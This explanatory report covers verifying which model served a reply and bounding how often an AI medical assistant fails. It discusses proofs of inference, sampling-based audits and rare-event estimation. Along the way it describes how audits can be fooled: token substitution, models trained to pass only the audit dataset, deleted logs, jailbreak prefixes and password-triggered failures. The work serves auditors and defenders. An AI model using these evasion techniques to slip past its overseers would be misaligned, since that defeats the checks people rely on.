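A proof of inference lets a verifier check mathematically which weights produced a reply, without trusting the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that it cannot later match to different weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that those weights generated the text. To do this, the provider encodes a record of the whole calculation, and a hash of that record determines which random checks the record must pass. Because the provider has to fix the record before it learns the checks, a false record almost certainly fails. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

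Until recently this was far too slow for large models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put zero-knowledge verification at thousands of times slower than simply running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at several universities and companies. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

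- The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 21 seconds on a single CPU thread.
- Proving uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

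Proving every reply would still take too much compute. If the medical assistant ran on a model like Maverick and each of its 10 million daily conversations had 1,024 tokens, the proofs would keep about 1,080 H100s running continuously. Spot checks would take far less, and they are possible because FlashProve can prove replies after the fact. An auditor who picks 30,000 customer conversations at random, after the provider has answered them, and receives a valid proof for each can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 came from other weights. One H100 could produce those proofs in a little over three days. A missing proof would have to count against the developer, which could otherwise decline to prove replies that came from other weights.

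FlashProve cannot yet confirm that a commercial product runs the model that was tested. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system handles at most 1,024 tokens per request and that the tests used public weights stored at 4-bit precision. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

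Song, who is developing a rival system, objects that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with integers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Over a long reply the two can diverge, leaving an honest provider without a valid proof. FlashProve-Next avoids this by committing to the calculation as the service runs it, along with the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. To save time, it checks only a random sample of the work. At its default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check would catch a provider that routes whole requests to a cheaper model, but it could miss a single changed token, which can turn 5 units of insulin into 50. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent takes about 6.6 times as much work and still allows a one-token change. The first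 version also doesn't cover separate filter models unless the provider commits to them too.

*Sable* (2026) describes proofs that reproduce a model's calculation bit for bit. An auditor can check each proof in 19 to 56 seconds on one CPU core. The proofs gradually reveal the weights, so they suit only models whose weights are already public.

All of these proofs refer to the committed weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) stresses that a valid proof does not tie those weights to an outside reference model or guarantee that the model does as much computation as its advertised size suggests. The auditor should therefore also demand proofs during its own tests and check that they use the same commitment as the proofs customers get.

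| Method | Cost | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison (CertClaim) | About 140 to 860 coding runs to calibrate, then 6 per audit, plus probe questions | The reference copy is genuine, and the provider treats the auditor like any customer |
| Hardware attestation | Servers with suitable chips | The manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to its owner |
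| Proof of inference (FlashProve) | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time, and 19 megabytes per request | The cryptography, the checking software, and the match between the integer version and the real service |

### A valid proof about a bad model

Identity evidence shows which model ran, but not how well it behaves. Even with perfect proof that release 12 generated every response in a day's 10 million conversations, every conversation could still contain dangerous advice.

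Some cryptographic schemes also try to cover behaviour. The developer keeps its weights secret and proves that the model it committed to reached a certain score on the auditor's dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can cheat many of these schemes without breaking the cryptography. It can engineer the training data to produce a model that does well on the audit dataset and badly elsewhere. In one demonstration, an attacker could certify a model as more than 99 percent accurate when it was less than 30 percent accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution.

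The certificate was correct about the audit dataset, but the score did not carry over to other data of the same kind, and most existing security definitions do not guarantee that it will. Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions and a general protocol that they prove meets them. An auditor can also block this trick by drawing the test questions at random after the developer has committed to its weights. A model that is right 30 percent of the time has about a 6 in a million chance of answering all 10 of 10 fresh questions correctly.

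## Bounding the failure rate by random sampling

Once the auditor knows which model is running, they can use a random sample of conversations to put an upper bound on how often it fails. This method suits traffic claims such as Claim A, that at most 1 conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous dosage advice. The auditor needs only black-box access, a judge and a way to draw conversations at random.

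### How many clean conversations are enough

If the assistant's true failure rate is p, a randomly drawn conversation contains no failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, this probability falls to 5 percent when n reaches 29,956, and it is lower at any higher rate. An auditor who finds no failure in 29,956 conversations can therefore confirm Claim A at 95 percent confidence. This means that the procedure would confirm a false claim at most 5 percent of the time, not that the claim is 95 percent likely to be true.

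Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the failure rate after n conversations without a failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives a bound of 1 percent after 300 conversations without a failure and 0.01 percent after 30,000.

If some conversations contain failures, the auditor can use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n draws, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5 percent. For one failure the equation is

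(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and the auditor needs about 47,400 conversations to confirm Claim A. With two failures it takes about 63,000.

The smallest possible test, which samples 29,956 conversations and allows no failures, often rejects models that meet the limit. An assistant that fails in 1 conversation in 20,000, half the limit, would be rejected 78 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 584,000. A larger test rejects fewer models that meet the limit. If the auditor samples about 267,000 conversations and accepts up to 18 failures, the assistant at half the limit passes about 92 percent of the time, and one just over the limit still passes only 5 percent of the time.

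Some certification schemes instead use Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of n independent draws, each between 0 and 1, falls short of the true mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With no failures observed and a limit of 1 in 10,000, t is 0.0001, and the auditor needs about 150 million conversations, 5,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

The difference comes from how much random variation each method allows for. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including a coin toss, which has a variance of 0.25. The exact method uses the much smaller variance of rare failures, which is about 0.0001 for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The gap also grows as the limit gets stricter, because halving the limit doubles the sample required by the exact method but quadruples the sample required by Hoeffding's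 inequality.

### What can invalidate the bound

The bound applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If the auditor writes 29,956 test questions instead of drawing from September's conversations, the result bounds the failure rate on questions like the auditor's. Even a perfectly random sample of September's conversations does not bound the failure rate after traffic changes.

The draws also have to be independent. Picking records at random from the full log achieves this even when failures cluster, because no pick depends on the others. Shortcuts such as sampling by user can break this independence. If the auditor reads 100 conversations from each of 300 users, and each user's conversations all fail or all succeed together, the auditor has 300 independent observations instead of 30,000, and the upper bound is 1 percent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically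 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

The model has to stay the same throughout the sample. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition for using test results to support a reliability claim. If the developer switches to a new version halfway through the 29,956 conversations, the new version has only 14,978 clean conversations, which gives a bound of 2 in 10,000. An unreliable judge also weakens the result. If it misses 20 percent of failures, the number of clean conversations needed rises from 29,956 to about 37,400.

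Finally, the auditor must not quietly extend or restart a test that went badly. An auditor might plan for 29,956 conversations, see one failure, and continue to 47,400 because the exact formula permits one failure at that size. A model just over the limit would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5 to 7.6 percent. Starting again with a fresh sample after a failed test would instead raise it to almost 10 percent.

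### Drawing from traffic that the developer holds

The developer usually holds the only full record of real conversations, so it could choose what the auditor sees. The auditor can remove most of that choice by making the developer fix the log before anyone knows which records will be in the sample:

1. At the end of September, the developer numbers all 300 million conversations and gives the auditor a hash of the log, in a form that lets the auditor check single records against it.
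2. A random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery, determines which records the auditor gets.
3. The developer hands over those records. Any record that is missing or does not match the hash counts as a failure.
4. The auditor, who has been holding conversations with the assistant through ordinary accounts all month, checks that they appear in the log.

The last step, using planted conversations to check that the log is complete, is the weakest. If the developer left out 1 percent of conversations at random, 300 planted conversations would have a 95 percent chance of revealing the omission. If it left out 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 for the same chance. A developer that deleted only dangerous replies would go undetected if the planted conversations produced only harmless ones. To rule that out, the auditor would have to inspect the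 software that writes the log or receive a hash of each conversation as soon as it ends.

Records can also be missing for legitimate reasons, since users delete conversations and some customers forbid storage. If 1 percent of September's conversations were missing when the auditor drew the sample, about 300 of the 29,956 sampled records would be unavailable, and counting them as failures would leave the claim unsupported. The auditor can reduce the loss by sampling every day. Otherwise, the developer has to exclude deleted conversations from the claim and state how many there were.

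### Exact bounds for language models

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Clopper-Pearson method to language models with a tool called LLMCert-B. The tool takes two prompts that differ only in the gender or race of the person they describe and adds the same randomly drawn prefix to both. The prefix may be a string of random tokens or a scrambled version of a known jailbreak, which is text written to make a model ignore its safety training. A detector then checks the model's answers for bias. After 50 draws, the tool reports a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

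Sampling revealed weaknesses that a fixed test had missed. On 250 pairs of prompts about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8 percent of the time without a prefix and 99.9 percent with the original jailbreak. With randomly modified jailbreaks, the lower and upper bounds on its rate of unbiased answers averaged 80 and 96 percent. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the bounds averaged 22 and 42 percent.

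The sample size limits what these certificates can show. Even if all 50 results are unbiased, the interval starts at 92.9 percent, so no model can get an upper bound on failure below 7.1 percent. Many of the study's strongest results are at this limit. Auditing Claim A would require about 600 times as many draws, but that is only 10 to 20 hours of computing at the reported speed of one or two minutes per certificate. The judge is a bigger obstacle, because the detector used for the profession prompts matched human judgments in only 76 percent of cases. The bound also applies to an average over the chosen prefixes, and the study describes its specifications as average-case because it did not search for the worst prefix.

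### A public limit and a "definitive" bound

In Levy and Perl's certification scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the domain, meaning the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must tolerate. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to compute what Levy and Perl call a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the failure rate. The system passes only if that bound does not exceed the acceptable rate. After a material update, the developer must repeat the test with the same acceptable rate and domain.

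The bound depends on RoMA, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed for classifiers. These are models that choose one label from a fixed list and give each label a confidence score. RoMA works on one input at a time:

1. It makes about 1,000 randomly altered copies of the input, such as a photograph with slightly changed pixels.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the highest confidence given to any wrong label.
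3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which rescales the scores using a power chosen to make them more bell-shaped, and tests again. If that also fails, it returns no result.
4. It fits a bell curve to the scores and calculates how often a score would exceed the threshold that counts as a failure.

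In one example, the threshold was 60 percent confidence in a wrong label, which was 1.74 standard deviations above the average score. Under the bell curve, about 4 percent of altered copies would score above that threshold.

Levy and Katz rejected simple counting because failures are so rare that it would take too many samples. The fitted curve lets them estimate the probability of failures that never appeared in the sample, but the estimate depends on the curve being right where there are no data. Fewer than 13 percent of their 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. After it, RoMA returned a result for 82 percent of images in one experiment and 90 percent in another.

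The normality test can check the curve only where there are scores, so it can't guarantee sound results, although Levy and Katz say it does. In a sample of 1,000 from a bell curve, the highest score is usually a little over three standard deviations above the average. To certify a failure rate of 1 in a billion, the threshold has to be six standard deviations above the average. Suppose that 1 altered copy in 10,000 triggers a flaw and gets a confident wrong label, while the scores of all the others follow a perfect bell curve with the threshold six standard deviations out. About 90 percent of samples of 1,000 would miss the flaw. From those samples, RoMA would report a failure rate of about 1 in a billion, when the true rate is 100,000 times higher.

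Even if the scores were perfectly normally distributed, RoMA's output would be an estimate rather than an upper bound. RoMA calculates the average and standard deviation from 1,000 scores, so both carry some error, which has a large effect on probabilities this far out on the curve. For an estimate of 1 in a billion, a 95 percent upper bound would be about 4 in a billion.

gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran RoMA on 100 images per category and averaged the results. The averages ranged from 99.52 percent robust for ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes, with an error tolerance of 5 percentage points. For ships, they put the chance of a larger error below 0.16 percent.

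That figure relies on a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that no score can fall outside. The researchers instead set the limits five standard deviations from the average observed score, again assuming normality. With the true limits of 0 and 1, the inequality would only show that the chance of overstating robustness by more than 5 points is at most 61 percent. gRoMA also skips images that the classifier gets wrong before any alteration. The classifier in this experiment was 93.7 percent accurate, so its ordinary error rate was many times the failure rate that gRoMA reported.

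Levy and Perl cite *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) as evidence of RoMA's accuracy. The paper tested RoMA on small networks for which another program could compute the true failure rate, and RoMA's estimates were within 1 percentage point. But the true rates ranged from about 10 to 95 percent, so a sample of 1,000 contains many failures, and an error of 1 point is 100 times Claim A's limit. The researchers also tested two versions of BERT, an older language model, trained here to classify film reviews. When they swapped in similar words, the scores were normally distributed for 82 and 75 percent of sentences. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The estimates were still close to the exact answer (94.44 against 94.61 percent in one case), but the failure rates were again above 5 percent.

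Levy and Perl call the dependence on normality the most critical threat to their framework. They also acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw and certify an unsafe system. Their remedy, narrowing the domain, can mean certifying a model for word substitutions instead of typing errors. That would make the calculation valid, but the certificate would not cover the typing errors people make when they ask a medical assistant about insulin.

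Levy and Perl's worked example is a camera system for automatic emergency braking, with a limit of 1 failure in a billion operating hours. The regulator divides this limit among hazards such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. The example contains no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl say the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99 percent confidence. They do not give the result, which is about 2.3 billion billion samples. The exact method would need 4.6 billion samples with no failures.

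The word "definitive" is therefore not justified. RoMA can help an engineer compare two classifiers, but its bound depends on an assumption that nobody can check at the failure rates that matter. It also needs confidence scores for a fixed list of labels, which a chat assistant's replies do not provide. For a limit like Claim A's, an authority could still fix the limit and the domain in advance and require the exact binomial test instead of RoMA.

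### Very low limits and the case for prior evidence

At a limit of 1 in a billion, the exact test also becomes impractical. The medical assistant would need 3 billion clean conversations, which is all its traffic for 300 days. Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that their interest began with requirements of less than 1 failure in a billion hours. Testing a single machine to show this at 95 percent confidence would take about 342,000 years of operation without failure.

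Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not measure reliability at such levels. They found that models that extrapolate from a program's improving record also required excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that such requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve and demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

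Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality.

One reply is that a test is seldom the only evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworks the RAND example with conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the test results. Few people can justify a complete prior, so the method requires only three things: a goal ε that the engineers were aiming for, the probability θ that they reached it, and a lower limit on the failure rate, which is above zero because a tyre can fail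 even if the software is perfect. Many priors fit these requirements, and the method uses the one that makes the system look worst after the test.

When the test is clean, the worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. If the system met its goal, its rate is exactly ε. If it missed the goal, its rate is just above the claimed limit p, where a clean run is easiest to explain as luck. After n clean trials, the probability that the limit holds is at least

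θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence needs 476 million.

For the medical assistant, suppose the goal is 1 failure in a million conversations and the true rate cannot be below 1 in a billion. The same method then gives the following sample sizes for Claim A.

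| Method, at 95 percent | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | about 150 million | about 150 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90 percent prior confidence | about 7,550 | about 122,600 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10 percent prior confidence | about 51,900 | about 166,500 |

A single failure in the sample more than cancels the benefit of a strong prior. The assessor said only that the assistant probably meets its goal of 1 failure in a million conversations and cannot do better than 1 in a billion. An assistant that meets the goal might therefore fail only once in a billion conversations, and if so, a failure in the sample is strong evidence that this assistant does not meet it.

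The effect can be even harsher when the records are more detailed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one case, an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred can never regain confidence, however long the monitor then runs without failing, because the prior allows for the possibility that a good monitor never fails in that way. An assessor whose log doesn't give the type of failure can regain confidence, but may end up trusting a monitor that the fuller record would not support. An auditor of the medical assistant should therefore record whether each failure was an overdose, a missed drug interaction or something else, along with the model version and the full conversation.

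The prior confidence is the hardest number to defend. Zhao and colleagues would base it on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be safe, and on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For a medical assistant, the backup might be a program that checks every dose against a drug reference and blocks any above the maximum. There is little comparable history for the language model itself. If the 90 percent comes from the developer's own staff, the developer has in effect shortened its own test by three-quarters, so an auditor should report how the result changes with a lower figure.

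Evidence from an earlier version of the system is also worth less than it seems. In the self-driving example, 69 million clean miles are enough for the original version. If the company then updates the software and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did.

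The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. If an assessor has grounds to believe only that the assistant fails less than once in a million conversations, no number of failure-free conversations could confirm a limit of one in a billion.

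## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

To confirm a limit of 1 in a million by random sampling, an auditor needs about 3 million conversations without a failure. Even at that rate, the medical assistant would give dangerous dosage advice ten times a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer samples. Some methods make failures more common during the test and correct for this afterwards, while others fit a curve to the near-failures and extend it. These methods can estimate rates of 1 in a million or even 1 in a billion, but they don't establish an upper bound.

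### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the auditor draws test cases from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each failure then gets a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of case x under the claim's input distribution and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate from N draws is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

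where F(xᵢ) is 1 if draw i is a failure and 0 if it is not. A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the claim defines its inputs with a program that generates random conversations. One conversation in 1,000 is about a child's insulin, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 of those and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is 1 in a million, so an ordinary sample of 100,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of containing no failure. The auditor instead draws 100,000 conversations that are all about children's insulin. Failures are now 1,000 times more common, so about 100 turn up, and each is weighted by 1/1,000 to correct for the oversampling. The estimate is 100 × 1/1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in a million, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million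 conversations for the same precision.

Now suppose the assistant also gives dangerous advice about warfarin, which adds 5 failures per million conversations and brings the true rate to 6 per million. The proposal contains no warfarin questions, so the auditor sees the same 100 failures and reports the same estimate with the same narrow interval. The estimate is now one sixth of the true rate, but the auditor cannot tell this from the data, because the interval reflects only chance variation among the cases the proposal generates.

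The same thing can happen when the proposal makes the warfarin failures very unlikely without excluding them. Importance sampling is unbiased (its average over many repetitions equals the true rate) as long as every possible failure has some probability under the proposal. Suppose the probability of a warfarin failure is 1 in 100 million under the proposal, 500 times less than under the program. In 999 tests out of 1,000, an auditor with 100,000 draws sees no warfarin failure and reports about 1 in a million. In the remaining test, a single warfarin failure with a weight of 500 raises the estimate to about 5,000 in a million. The average is the true rate, 6 in a million, but almost every auditor reports a rate six times too low.

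Most of the methods below use an optimization procedure to build the proposal, and nobody can tell by inspection which failures it leaves out, whereas it is easy to notice that warfarin is missing from a list of drugs.

### Low probability estimation

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) named this problem low probability estimation and introduced a benchmark for it. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a precisely defined property on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution, when the probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

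"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. Each method had to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. The true rates came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. The test used 256 tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them.

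Two of the methods used importance sampling. Both found prompts that favour the target token by using gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. One adjusted the probabilities of tokens at each position separately. The other changed a prompt one token at a time, so it could also use combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require a failing input. The auditor records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure. The better version splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, assuming the parts vary independently. This turns n recordings into n² synthetic ones.

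Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still argue for more work on extrapolation, because importance sampling doesn't work when inputs that cause the failure are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the hash as random, however, gives the right probability immediately. A failure that only a secret password triggers would be just as hard to find.

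*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) re-evaluated the methods on the same benchmark under conditions closer to an auditor's. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero. The 2024 scoring rule is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true answers, which an auditor doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu dropped the adjustment and used a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

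The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When the two were penalized about equally, a new method by Parulekar and Liu, which searches the space of activations in stages, beat the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method overtook the new one because it tends to overestimate. Auditors would prefer overestimates to underestimates, but this tendency comes from an independence assumption that happens to fail in that direction on these models. On other models, it could lead to underestimates.

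Even the rates treated as true are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48 percent. Neither study tested natural prompts or failures longer than one token, so their rankings may not hold for a chat assistant.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues start from a different question. If an auditor has tried 1,000 prompts, how bad will the worst of 100,000 be? Their method uses elicitation probabilities because these distinguish prompts that look equally safe when the auditor tries each of them once. The forecast has five steps:

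1. Draw m prompts from the distribution expected in deployment and calculate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share S of prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest and 10/m for the tenth.
4. Fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b to these ten points.
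5. For a deployment with n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The result is the forecast elicitation probability of the worst prompt.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose tail is approximately a straight line on this scale.

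Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 dosage questions, and the fitted line gives the tenth-worst question an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst one 10⁻⁴. As S falls tenfold, from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 questions and 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000. Every tested question was within Claim B's limit of 1 percent, but the forecast is that some question in deployment will exceed it. This forecast is very sensitive to the probabilities at the top of the line. If the line gave the worst tested question a probability of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be only 0.03 percent.

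In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to output a specific piece of harmful information. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual highest. They also tested a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

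The Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for the simpler method. The Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, which, given their average error, implies that the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. A developer who used the Gumbel forecast as an upper limit would therefore have been wrong about one time in three, whereas a 95 percent upper bound may be wrong at most one time in 20.

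The researchers also tested a version that needs only black-box access. They sampled 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But this task was easier, because with 100 replies per prompt, an elicitation probability far below 1 percent is usually estimated as zero.

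In all these experiments, the test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their prompts in response to the model, as real attackers do. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, but the medical assistant's 10 million daily conversations are 10,000 times larger than a test of 1,000 questions. The forecasts also have no error bars, so an auditor cannot tell a good forecast from one that is off by a factor of 3,000.

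### Altering the model to make failures common

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate its elicitation probability when that is too low to measure by counting. The proposal is then a distribution over replies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build this distribution by retraining a copy of the model to fail more often. They sample replies from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

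This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the ratio is off by 10 percent in the same direction at each of 50 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of 117. The training therefore penalizes the copy for moving away from the original model's token probabilities, and the penalty grows automatically when the weights become too uneven.

Training also needs a signal before any failure has occurred. In most of the tests, the event was the appearance of a chosen word in the reply, and the signal was the probability of that word at each step. Yang and colleagues explain that the signal can reward some harmless replies without much damage, but it must cover every important kind of failure. A signal that rewards only insulin errors would reproduce the warfarin problem. Nobody has an equally direct signal for dangerous dosage advice in general.

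The tests covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion, both tiny by current standards. For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token reply, about 1,100 replies from the GPT-2 copy were enough to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95 percent of the time, while ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Even counting the compute used to train the copy, the method took about 950 times less compute than ordinary sampling. The rarest words tested had probabilities near 1 in a billion.

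The savings shrank when the event could happen in more ways. When the reply had to contain three given words in any order, the best saving was 11-fold. For the more common combinations, retraining took more compute than ordinary sampling would have. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a related approach that shifts the model's activations instead of its weights. Yang and colleagues report that it reduced the number of samples needed 10- to 20-fold for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

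### Copying the attempts that come closest

Splitting methods leave the model unchanged and spend more of the budget on attempts that seem to be heading for a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to partly written replies. Suppose 1,000 replies are in progress, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them look dangerous. The program replaces those 10 with 500 copies drawn from them and keeps 500 drawn from the other 990. The 500 dangerous copies still have a total weight of 1 percent, so each has a weight of 1/50,000. The model then continues all 1,000 replies, and the program repeats the resampling at later checkpoints. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the replies that end in failure.

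The estimate is unbiased however the program groups the replies, but poor grouping makes it very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, where the rare event was a toxic story. For one prompt, about 13 of 1,048,576 ordinary samples were toxic, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Compared with ordinary sampling, the method was about twice as efficient when it grouped replies first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score, but less than half as efficient when it used the toxicity score alone. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates across runs was larger than their average.

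In the same paper, Liu and colleagues report a real case of the missed route. Two methods that use a proposal both came within 8 percent of the reference rate for toxic stories. The researchers then broadened the definition of toxic and reused the same samples. The reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, but the proposal-based estimates rose only to 11.3 and 12.1, about 60 percent too low. The proposals had concentrated on the worst stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The splitting estimates stayed within 15 percent of the reference rate, and most were within 3 percent. An auditor who built a proposal around overdoses and later decided to count missing insulin warnings would have the same problem and need a new proposal.

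Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a chain of more likely events, each contained in the one before. The failure probability is the product of the chances of moving from each event to the next, so six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of 1 in a million. With 20,000 cases per step, this takes about 120,000 cases, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 million for an error of 10 percent. The auditor has to define what counts as closer to failure at every step, which engineers have traditionally done by hand.

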